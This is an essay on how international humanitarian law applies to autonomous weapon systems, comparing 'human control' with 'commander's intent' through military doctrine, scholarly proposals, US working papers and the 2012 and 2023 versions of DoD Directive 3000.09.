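# Commander's intent and human judgement in the control of autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law

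## The weapons, the law and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly against incoming missiles and enemy radars. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, regulates these weapons well enough or whether a separate treaty is needed. Much of the discussion concerns the role people must play once a machine can find and strike a target unaided. Some governments describe that role as human control over the weapon. Others, led by the United States, emphasise human judgement about the use of force and whether the weapon carries out the intent of the commander using it.

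*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses much the same definition. It gives more weight to the tasks the machine performs than to how autonomous the whole system is. A drone that navigates by itself but strikes only targets a pilot has picked therefore falls outside the definition, while a landmine falls inside it because the victim's footstep sets it off without anyone deciding at that moment that it should explode. The US Department of Defense used nearly identical words in a 2012 directive, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The department replaced that directive with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. In March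 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still found no internationally agreed definition. In September the states meeting in Geneva adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that it leaves key questions open.

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes if and when its sensors register a match with a target profile, whereas a person who drops a guided bomb picks the target and sends the bomb to it. The profile is the set of sensor characteristics (a shape, a heat or radar signature, a speed, a direction of travel) that makes the weapon treat something as a target. People choose the profile in advance and decide where and for how long to switch the weapon on. But as Bruun and colleagues point out, they will not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances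 of the resulting force. Most of the legal difficulty stems from this uncertainty.

### Three weapons already in use

A close-in weapon system is a radar-directed, rapid-fire gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. A missile flying low over the sea may leave the crew only seconds to react, so the gun has an automatic mode. Its radar searches for contacts, and its computer compares the speed and course of each one with the profile of an incoming missile and fires on a match. The crew decides whether and when to switch this mode on, but does not choose the target or the moment of firing. A sailor watches the system and can break off an engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes this pattern as typical of present practice. Operators supervise almost all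 autonomous weapons in real time, many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and most are used only where civilians are absent. Supervision is less effective when events move quickly, because a sailor with three seconds to react may be too late to stop the first burst, even if he can stop the second.

An anti-radar missile detects radar emissions and steers towards their source. Aircrew usually fire it at a particular radar that they have located or that is tracking their aircraft. In that case a person has selected the target, and the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that somebody has already defined. The crew of some aircraft can also fire the missile towards an area where they expect a certain type of radar to switch on. They then choose the type of target, the area and a short flight time, but the missile's receiver determines which emitter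 it hits. Whether the missile counts as autonomous therefore depends on how the crew uses it. The crew ordinarily cannot recall it after launch.

The loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, lengthens the time between launch and strike because it circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Many models send video to an operator who chooses the target, and these are not autonomous weapons when used that way. Others, such as the Israeli Harpy, search for radar emissions and attack the source on their own. The people who launch this second type choose the search area, the kind of radar and the length of the flight, but not the particular radar it will strike, and they cannot know what will be next to that radar an hour or two later. The ICRC places loitering munitions among the "offensive" systems with which militaries are widening both the range of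 targets for autonomous weapons and the situations in which they use them.

### The rules on attacks

The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. They apply to attacks, which article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Using a ship's gun to shoot down a missile is therefore an attack in the legal sense, and so is using a munition that hunts for radars. The table lists the provisions, the matching rules in the ICRC's study of customary law, and the people who have to apply them.

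| Rule | Protocol I | Customary rules | Who must apply it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Arts 48, 51(2), 52 | 1, 7 | The parties to the conflict, through those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks | At all times |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Art. 51(4)–(5) | 11–13 | The same people | In choosing a weapon and in each use of it |
| Proportionality | Arts 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 | Those who plan, decide on or launch the attack | Beforehand, on what they can expect |
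| Precautions in attack | Art. 57 | 15–21 | Chiefly those who plan or decide on the attack | From planning until the attack is over, as far as feasible |

Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects people who are *hors de combat*, out of the fight, because they have surrendered or because wounds or sickness have left them defenceless. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. A warship or a military radar qualifies by its nature and will usually still qualify an hour later. A civilian truck that soldiers use to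 reach the front qualifies only while they are using it. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the Protocol presumes that it is civilian.

The last phrase of the test, "at the time", is hard to apply to a weapon that strikes some time after a person activates it. The ICRC concludes that states should allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and should ban those that attack people, because a soldier's status can change within seconds and gestures of surrender have no fixed form. The argument is strong on the facts, but article 52 contains no such limit, and the ICRC presents it as a rule for a future treaty, derived from existing law.

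An attack is indiscriminate under article 51(4) if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, if they use a method or means that cannot be so directed, or if they use one whose effects they cannot limit as IHL requires. A weapon may fail this test in all its normal uses because of its design, or a sound weapon may fail it because of where someone uses it. In the ICRC's example of the second kind, a user activates a weapon against a certain type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off. The attack would be unlawful even if the weapon worked exactly as designed. Lawyers disagree about whether the "specific military objective" of a weapon that works from a target profile can be a class of targets or must be one identified target.

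Proportionality concerns lawful targets with civilians nearby. It forbids an attack when the incidental harm it "may be expected" to do to civilians or their property is too great for the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the test is about what was "expected" and "anticipated", commanders are judged by what they could reasonably foresee when they launched the attack, and a bad result does not by itself prove a violation. A commander who launches the loitering munition may know that it will destroy a radar of a given type but not whether the radar will be in a field or beside a block of flats. The ICRC reasons that, since nobody can weigh a particular strike in advance, the commander must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would pass the test. The commander has a little more latitude in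 assessing military advantage. If strikes on several radars all serve one assault on an air-defence system, the commander may assess the advantage of each in the light of the whole assault.

Article 57, on precautions, requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. Where circumstances permit, they must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect. Attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

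The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to a munition that nobody can contact after launch. One could argue that the duty lapses because cancelling is not feasible. The ICRC answers that the choice of weapon is itself subject to precautions. If the attacker could have reduced the danger to civilians by using another weapon that allowed a person to intervene, the law may have required that choice. This seems right as a reading of article 57, although much depends on the facts. An attacker with no other practicable weapon, or one operating in empty desert, would not obviously have to give up the munition.

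All of these duties fall on people. Bruun and colleagues report wide agreement that IHL addresses humans, not machines, and that people may still rely on machines for part of the work, though the limits of that reliance are disputed. It is also unsettled when an attack begins. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, there may be nobody in a position to make the assessment the law requires. The ICRC therefore holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, and that the user must assess at activation all reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike. It acknowledges that other views exist.

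Some important military powers are not parties to the Protocol, including the United States, which signed but did not ratify it, and Türkiye. The Protocol does not bind these states as a treaty, but they are still bound by customary international law, the rules that arise from general practice that states accept as law. Customary law includes the core of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but it may not include the Protocol's exact wording, which matters in negotiations. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said in September 2026 that Türkiye's acceptance of a Geneva text full of the word "must" did not mean it acknowledged that the text reflected settled custom.

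### The Convention, the experts and consensus

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that came into force in 1983. Its separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and states can add new ones. Japan's delegate put the number of parties at 128 in a September 2026 session, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, held three between 2014 and 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations. States outside the Convention, international organisations and campaign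 groups may also attend. The group cannot make law, and it reports to the parties, who decide what to do next. Its mandate from 2023 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker.

Both the group and the parties work by consensus, so a text passes only if no state party objects. Even the group's chair is chosen this way (UN, 2022). The rounds of 2020 and 2021 ended without agreed conclusions. From 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked through successive drafts known as the rolling text. The group's *Rolling Text* on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) still carried the proviso that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. A few days later Austria complained that a few delegations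 had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026 with the question of treaty negotiations before it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. That majority would be enough to win a vote, but not to reach consensus. States such as India and South Korea defend the forum because it keeps the major military powers in the talks.

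### Control or intent

Few delegations at the Geneva talks deny that IHL governs autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what connection it requires between the person and the weapon. Austria holds that humans must always remain in control. The ICRC wants that control to include limits on targets, area and duration, together with effective supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. Others start from the commander's purpose. On this view, an attack meets the law's requirements if people have judged it lawful and the weapon reliably does what they meant it to do, even if nobody could have intervened once it was under way. US policy leans in this direction. FAS reported that the 2012 directive aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which are roughly strikes on people or things that the operators did not mean to hit. Several governments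 take positions between these two. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form, and Türkiye denies that the word "control" adds any standard to existing law.

For these weapons, the two tests, control and intent, can give opposite answers. A sailor may have a hand on the switch of the ship's gun while it fires on a friendly helicopter whose course happened to fit the profile. The sailor had control, but nobody intended the result. A loitering munition may destroy exactly the type of radar its commander wanted destroyed, two hours after launch, with nobody able to recall it. If the enemy had moved the radar next to a hospital in those two hours, the commander might well have refused the strike, despite having meant to destroy such a radar. This raises the question of whether people must be able to control such a weapon, or whether it is enough that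 it does what they intended.

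## What commander's intent means in military doctrine

Commander's intent is a message from a commander to other people. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a manual on how officers direct their forces, uses the definition common to all the US services, which describes the intent as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the end state the commander wants. It should enable subordinates to pursue that result without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. It rarely needs more than a short paragraph. Commanders write it themselves, deliver it face to face if they can, and try to word it so that soldiers two levels down will remember it.

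A commander's intent may contain a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose explains how the operation serves the higher commander's plan, which is broader than the reason for any single task. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as holding a piece of ground. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, including the enemy's position and the situation of civilians. Officers have disagreed about how much of this to write down. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the army dropped key tasks from the intent in 2010 because some commanders were writing long lists of instructions, then restored them in 2012. The article criticizes the shorter version for leaving subordinates with almost nothing to plan from. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* reports that Marine Corps staff trainers have also seen commanders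 struggle to write a good intent statement.

The current NATO definition, in *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), differs in some details. It generally combines a purpose with one or more objectives. In *AJP-01*, NATO's senior doctrine publication, "end state" means the conditions on which the North Atlantic Council, a political body, would end NATO's involvement. NATO adds that the intent should respect applicable law and include a clear statement on protecting civilians, so it should cover some of what the force must avoid as well as what it must achieve. The US definition has no such clause, although the US Army separately requires commanders to ensure that their soldiers follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force).

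### From Prussia to mission command

The practice goes back to Prussia. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena, reformers looked for a way to command large armies spread over wide battlefields. They recognised that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did. This led to *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), in which a commander gave subordinates a goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit, and let them choose the means. The army expected subordinates to respond to what they saw, even if that meant going against earlier instructions. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, promoted the method because he thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

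American officers had worked in a similar way. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" but wanted to see his plan. Sherman's reply restated the aim and inferred from it that he should keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. The reply let Grant check that Sherman had understood him.

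Armies now call this approach mission command. The 2022 edition of AJP-01 made it NATO's overarching philosophy of command, but doctrine does not reliably show what officers do. *Multinational Mission Command* (2025) draws on 33 interviews with senior NATO leaders to examine the gap between doctrine and practice.

### Departing from an order

The US Army expects subordinates to follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. They must then consider whether a different action would further the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. If there is time, they contact the commander and recommend a course of action. If they cannot get through, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from the order and report when they can. The army calls this duty disciplined initiative. The intent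 also limits that initiative, since subordinates may change how they pursue the commander's aim but may not replace it with their own.

For commander's intent to work, officers and soldiers need enough shared training to read a situation in similar ways, and they need to know the reasons for a task as well as the task itself. Their superiors must trust them and tolerate honest mistakes. Under rule 154 in the ICRC's study of customary law, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. A commander's intent is therefore addressed to someone who can, and sometimes must, refuse. Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do, because the army allows them to delegate authority but not responsibility.

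Commanders decide how much freedom to give each subordinate based on training, trust, risk and how legally or ethically ambiguous the situation is. NATO warns that units acting on their own without knowing the full situation may fire on friendly forces. The US manual lists the commander's intent among the means of controlling an operation, alongside orders and standard procedures. The opposition between intent and control in the Geneva talks therefore has little basis in the doctrine that the word "intent" comes from.

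### The bridge

Suppose a patrol in enemy-held territory has orders to blow up a road bridge at 6:00 a.m. The purpose, given in the brigade commander's intent, is to keep the enemy's tanks from crossing the river before the brigade has formed a new line on the far bank. At 5:40, the lieutenant leading the patrol sees the tank column turn round and drive away.

The order still requires an explosion at six, but the lieutenant knows its purpose, so she can ask what the explosion would now achieve. She tries the radio, and if the brigade answers, she reports and asks for a decision. If nobody answers, she might leave the charges in place, delay the explosion and watch the road. She could then still stop the tanks if they came back, and the brigade would keep a bridge it may want for a counter-attack. She could be wrong, since the enemy may have turned round to deceive her. Under mission command,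 commanders accept some such mistakes so that the person who can see the road can make the decision.

She also has a legal reason to reconsider. A road bridge normally serves civilians, and this one became a military objective because of its location and because the enemy was about to use it. Once the tanks have gone, she has to ask whether destroying it still offers a definite military advantage. It may, if the column is likely to return. If destroying the bridge no longer offers that advantage, the attack would be unlawful, even though the order was lawful when the brigade issued it.

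If the job went to a loitering munition that held only the coordinates of the crossing and a target profile fitting the bridge, the munition would arrive at six, its sensors would register a match, and it would dive. It would do this even though the tanks had left, because its data would include nothing about tanks or the brigade's new line.

This is arguably hardly an autonomous weapon, since a person has already picked the bridge. Suppose instead that the munition carries a profile of tanks and circles over the crossing. With the column gone, nothing matches the profile and the bridge survives, as the commander would have wanted. But the munition would behave the same way whatever the commander's purpose was. If the brigade then sends its own tanks over the bridge in pursuit, and the profile does not distinguish the two sides' vehicles, the munition will attack them.

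The munition would do better than the lieutenant if the enemy's turn was a trick, because it would destroy the bridge on schedule while the lieutenant waited. Its users could also add conditions, such as striking the bridge only if heavy vehicles are approaching. But somebody has to think of each condition before launch, whereas the lieutenant can work out from the purpose what to do in a case that nobody foresaw.

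### Three meanings of intent

The munition that destroyed the empty bridge did not carry out its commander's intent in the doctrinal sense. The brigade commander wanted to keep the tanks away from the new line, and by six o'clock that may no longer have required destroying the bridge.

In weapons policy, "intent" often means the effect that a commander wants from a weapon. Here the commander wanted the bridge broken, and the munition did exactly that. The US argument that weapons should carry out their commanders' intent relies largely on this narrower meaning. But NATO cautions that the consequences of action in war are so unpredictable that planners cannot deliver effects and "can only intend to create them". A more accurate munition is more likely to destroy the right bridge, but its accuracy does not make destroying that bridge more useful.

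Criminal lawyers use "intent" for a state of mind, namely what an accused person meant to do, or knew would happen, when acting. A commander who launched the munition at half past five, honestly believing that the tanks were about to cross the bridge, did not mean to destroy a civilian bridge, even if the bridge was no longer a military objective half an hour later. Criminal liability for such a result is a separate question from whether the weapon worked or the operation succeeded.

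These meanings are easy to confuse because a successful attack usually satisfies the first two at once. A test strike on a range can show that a weapon produces the effect its user wants, but not that it would still serve an operation's purpose after circumstances change.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Unlike the simple munition at the bridge, a more capable machine might take in the purpose of an operation and revise its actions, and a commander would then have to decide whether to trust it. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016), an American law professor and retired army officer, describes soldiers as the original autonomous weapon systems. No commander can be certain that a soldier will obey the law under fire, yet sending soldiers into battle is lawful. According to Corn, this is because training, discipline and responsible command create enough confidence that soldiers will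 use their judgement within the law. He argues that a weapon able to reason much as a person does should be lawful too, provided its users have at least as much confidence in it.

Corn acknowledges that commanders would have to gain that confidence differently. A commander keeps shaping a soldier's judgement long after basic training, but has almost no influence on how an autonomous weapon makes decisions, and so has to trust it largely on faith. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement who goes into combat straight from basic training, but adds that even the replacement would start to absorb the unit's habits.

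Corn therefore moves most of the safeguards to the period before the armed forces adopt the weapon. The military command that wants it would define its "task and purpose", a formula borrowed from tactical orders. An infantry unit's task might be to breach an obstacle and its purpose to let friendly troops through, while a weapon's task might be to find and suppress enemy air defences. The state would hold the weapon to stricter standards of legal compliance than a soldier. Lawyers who really understand the software would then review the weapon, as article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Corn would also make the officials who approve the weapon, rather than the commander who uses it, answerable for failures the officials should have foreseen.

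The proposal is a sensible way to test weapons, but it does not turn a weapon into a subordinate in the doctrinal sense. Officials would settle the "task and purpose" during procurement, perhaps years before the operation. Their approval could give a commander grounds to believe that the weapon will find air defences and leave civilians alone, but the weapon would still lack the reason for a specific attack, such as why a brigade needs a bridge destroyed that morning. Corn points out that mission command depends on trust between people and on subordinates who show initiative, and he expects that many commanders may reject such weapons for that reason.

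Another weakness is his claim that experts can "debug" artificial intelligence to a degree of certainty that no one could reach about a human mind. He holds the weapon to a stricter standard than the soldier partly for this reason and partly because the commander lacks influence over the weapon. The claim is doubtful for systems that learn from data. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the object fits the system's model, and an enemy may have built the object out of cardboard to fool the sensor.

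Corn's analogy also has little bearing on the weapons already in service. He defends the automatic gun on a warship because very little apart from an incoming missile is likely to set it off at sea. He does not compare it to a soldier, since it cannot tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. An anti-personnel mine cannot make this distinction either, and many states have banned it because civilians may walk where it lies. With both weapons, a commander's confidence has to come from where and how they are used. This seems a better guide to the munition at the bridge than any comparison with a new recruit.

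### Instructions given in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes something closer to a contract. Some autonomous systems act too fast for a person to follow, some so slowly that attention drifts, and others in large numbers at once, so she asks whether a commander could make the important decisions beforehand and still be responsible for the results. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

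The military version, an "advance control directive", would follow a long period of planning. The commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The directive would describe the system, the conditions in which it may operate and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the relevant legal duties, and who is responsible for what. The commander would sign it, and more senior officers would need to understand its main decision points. Devitt holds that the system must fulfil the commander's intent so that there is a legal link between the commander and the state that deploys the system. She argues that a justified weapon should have such a directive, but does not argue that any particular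 weapon is justified.

This could work at the bridge. If the enemy turned back in some of the simulated missions, the planners could include an instruction to call off the strike when no vehicles were approaching. The munition would then hold off, as the lieutenant did, and a named person would have authorised that choice.

Advance directives depend on foresight, and Devitt's own medical evidence is discouraging. She reports extensive findings that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition and choices change quickly near the end of life. She answers that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind or deviate from what they authorised. That makes the machine more predictable, but a human subordinate's ability to deviate is the main reason for having a commander's intent. Devitt cites the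 battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She also accepts that orders for machines will have to spell out many more options than orders for people. Such a directive is closer to the detailed plans that Moltke distrusted than to a short statement of purpose.

The medical comparison also fails because doctors and relatives can interpret a patient's directive at the bedside when something unexpected happens, but nobody can do this for a munition out of radio contact. The patient also accepts risks to his own body, while the commander signs off on harm to others. Devitt replies that commanders still risk legal liability and lasting moral distress. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't mean that the people the weapon could harm have consented.

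Her less controversial examples include a torpedo sent to disable a ship, a task with relatively few surprises to plan for. A bridge used by two armies and the local population would need a much longer directive. If the directive's writers overlooked a case, the munition would still strike whatever matched its target profile.

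## The argument that a weapon should carry out its commander's intent

The United States made its fullest case for intent in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper for the GGE in August 2018. The paper describes the key issue as ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and of the people who operate the weapons. It names two practical aims: fewer unintended engagements, and weapons that let people exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force. It leaves out human control because the US delegation thought governments understood the term in too many ways and that focusing on it would obscure the real difficulties.

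### From lawful intent to lawful effects

Under this argument, IHL places duties on combatants and commanders, so a weapon does not itself have to determine whether something is a military objective. A commander can make that judgement and then use a fairly simple weapon. One US example is an autonomous weapon that can operate only inside the grounds of an enemy headquarters. If the whole complex is a military objective, the United States considers this much like shelling the area with artillery. Another weapon might react only to emissions that civilian equipment generally does not produce, as radar-hunting weapons already do.

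The argument also depends on commanders intending lawful operations, which the paper assumes without defending. The assumption is reasonable as a description of what most armed forces train and order their officers to do, but it is not true of every commander.

On this argument, a weapon that does what a law-abiding commander intends should also have lawful effects. Making weapons more reliable therefore helps commanders comply with the law, because a more reliable weapon is more likely to hit what the commander lawfully decided to hit. The United States says only that weapons that do what commanders intend "can effectuate" their intention to comply with the law, not that they will.

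The United States points out that the existing treaties, including the CCW and its protocols, are meant to secure distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, not to increase human control as such. It says that control may be a useful means to those ends but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

The paper uses the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to show that less control can serve a person's intentions better. The system takes over from the pilot when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. This serves the pilot's intentions, since hardly any pilot ever wants to fly into the ground. The example applies less well to targets, because whether a commander wants a certain truck destroyed depends on who is in it, what is beside it and how the battle is going.

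### Missiles that find their own targets

The United States also argues from weapons that many states already own. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on targets that a person has identified. The High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) and the SMArt 155 artillery shell can sense categories of target that people have programmed into them, and steer themselves to whatever they find. According to the United States, neither kind of weapon takes decisions away from people. It argues that the sensors and programming produce the military effect a force intends better than an unguided weapon would, and that "smart" weapons have in that sense increased states' control over force.

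The argument is convincing for the Javelin. The gunner has chosen a tank, and the missile's guidance makes it more likely to hit that tank rather than the farmhouse behind it. The HARM is a harder case when its crew fires it at an area rather than at a particular radar. The paper uses the phrase "specific military effects" for both, and so does not address the disputed question of whether intending to destroy a class of objects is specific enough.

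The examples show that autonomy in the last stage of an attack is not new and that many governments have accepted it. They are weaker evidence about weapons that search for hours, because the anti-radar missile's short flight leaves little time for the situation to change.

### Care as well as intent

Seven months later, the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) explained how a force could apply IHL to such weapons in practice. It repeated that the duties fall on people and added that a command divides them among its personnel. The officer who controls the resources for a precaution may decide whether it is feasible, while another unit warns civilians. Everyone who takes part in an attack must still show due regard for the civilian population. The United States would measure due regard by the general practice of states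 and the common standards of the military profession.

The US paper also distinguishes an attack from activating a weapon, and says that merely switching a system on may not be an attack. The ICRC, by contrast, treats the attack as beginning when the weapon is activated. The practical difference may be small, because the US paper also calls for the commander to weigh the risk to civilians that activating the weapon would create.

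In the simplest of the paper's three scenarios, an operator sees an enemy anti-aircraft missile battery and fires a missile at it. The missile compares the emissions it detects with a stored library and guides itself to the battery. The legal analysis is almost the same as for an unguided weapon, because the operator has chosen the target. If tests show that this guidance only makes the missile more accurate, the operator may rely on it, and using it could count as a precaution to protect civilians. If the guidance made the missile strike civilian objects at random, the missile would be inherently indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

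A different problem arises when a machine advises a person on what to strike, as a radar does when it calculates where incoming shells came from. The United States lists several things that bear on whether an officer may rely on such an assessment:

- how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones;
- whether the officer gives its output the right weight beside other information;
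- how urgent the decision is.

Striking on the machine's assessment would seem reasonable if the machine is rarely wrong, intelligence reports support the assessment and the unit is in combat. If the machine is often wrong, its assessment does not fit the surroundings and there is no hurry, the officer should look for more information first. The remaining scenario concerns weapons, such as rocket interceptors, that engage targets nobody knew about when the system was switched on. The United States considers that these too can comply with the law.

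The 2019 paper corrects a weakness in the earlier argument. As the ICRC's troop-carrier example showed, an attack can be unlawful even when the weapon faithfully carries out a lawful intention. Under IHL, lawfulness also depends on what the commander should have expected and what precautions were feasible. The United States accepts this in 2019, and says that even when the expected harm is not excessive, the commander should take further feasible steps, such as monitoring the weapon or fitting it with a mechanism that deactivates it. Together, the two papers defend a better position than the first alone, namely that commanders must form their intentions with care and the weapon must then carry them out reliably.

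### How Directive 3000.09 tries to secure fidelity

The US papers rely on a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, for the second half of that position. The directive dates from November 2012, and Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted it, later published a commentary on the 2023 version. It covers guided munitions that can select targets but excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unguided munitions. Its general rule is that a weapon's design must let users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the rest is about making weapons behave as their users expect.

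The Department of Defense first requires developers to check the weapon's hardware and software and to try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which appears only when a system operates in a complex environment. For example, two munitions might each search an area correctly on their own but repeatedly divert each other when they fly together. After software changes, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work.

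The weapon must also complete an engagement within limits that match its users' intentions. If it cannot, it must either break off or get further input from an operator. Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition to search a valley for radars for two hours, and it detects one five minutes after the time is up. It may not attack without further input from its operator, and if the enemy is jamming the radio, it has to break off. The rule therefore gives some protection even without a working link, but only when the weapon would cross a limit that somebody has already set. If the munition instead detected a radar beside a school bus after 90 minutes, attacking it would cross no limit of time or place.

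The directive calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that report the system's status, and that give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have the necessary training. The 2018 paper supports the training requirement with studies of the Patriot air-defence system, which has shot down friendly aircraft. The United States concludes from these studies that operator error often causes such failures and that better training and procedures could prevent them. Field commanders must use a weapon in ways that fit its design, testing and approval.

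The directive has no general rule that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the system, although the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes it as requiring this in practice. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator can override, but is not limited to them. The closest provision is a principle for artificial intelligence that the department added in 2023, under which it will build in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

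Finally, senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In the current version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to anything that is not a target, that the test plans are adequate, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Weapons that strike only what an operator has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, which would normally include a ship's automatic gun. A new munition that finds and attacks radars by itself would need both approvals.

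Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works, because no public record shows whether it has improved or stopped any weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had been through the review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual systems.

### What changed in 2023

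The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news report, said that the directive's core was unchanged and that the update reflected changes in technology, the department's organisation and the security environment. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group to support the reviews, and saw no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also thought the policy had not changed radically, and for that reason called it an inadequate response to the risks. Some of the smaller changes matter for the argument from intent.

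| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | They "ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | They "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Minimising failures | No statement of how far to go | Reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives |
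| Changes to an approved weapon | No express rule on a new review | Substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings require one |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed platforms and installations | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons linked by network to the site they defend |
| Urgent waivers | Available, except for the legal review | Available, with no stated exception |

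Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the directive's new wording on confidence a softer requirement. It may also be more realistic, as no amount of testing can guarantee how complicated software will behave in a war. But the directive does not say how much confidence is sufficient, and it leaves a research official to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The new limit on area tightens the rules. As Scharre reads it, any autonomous weapon the department fields must now be limited in both time and geography. He stresses the rule on changed weapons, which would apply if engineers gave a radar-hunting munition a new set of targets. But he notes that a supervised weapon may now defend a base from a distance, without people beside it who could shut it down by hand.

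Two deletions from the Department of Defense's 2012 text do not seem to remove any safeguard altogether. The 2012 text required that certain weapons on uncrewed platforms not start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text omits this requirement, but a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as having an autonomous mode, and so would generally need senior approval. The second deletion apparently allows a waiver to cover the legal review that forms part of senior approval, but the Department separately requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all such weapons.

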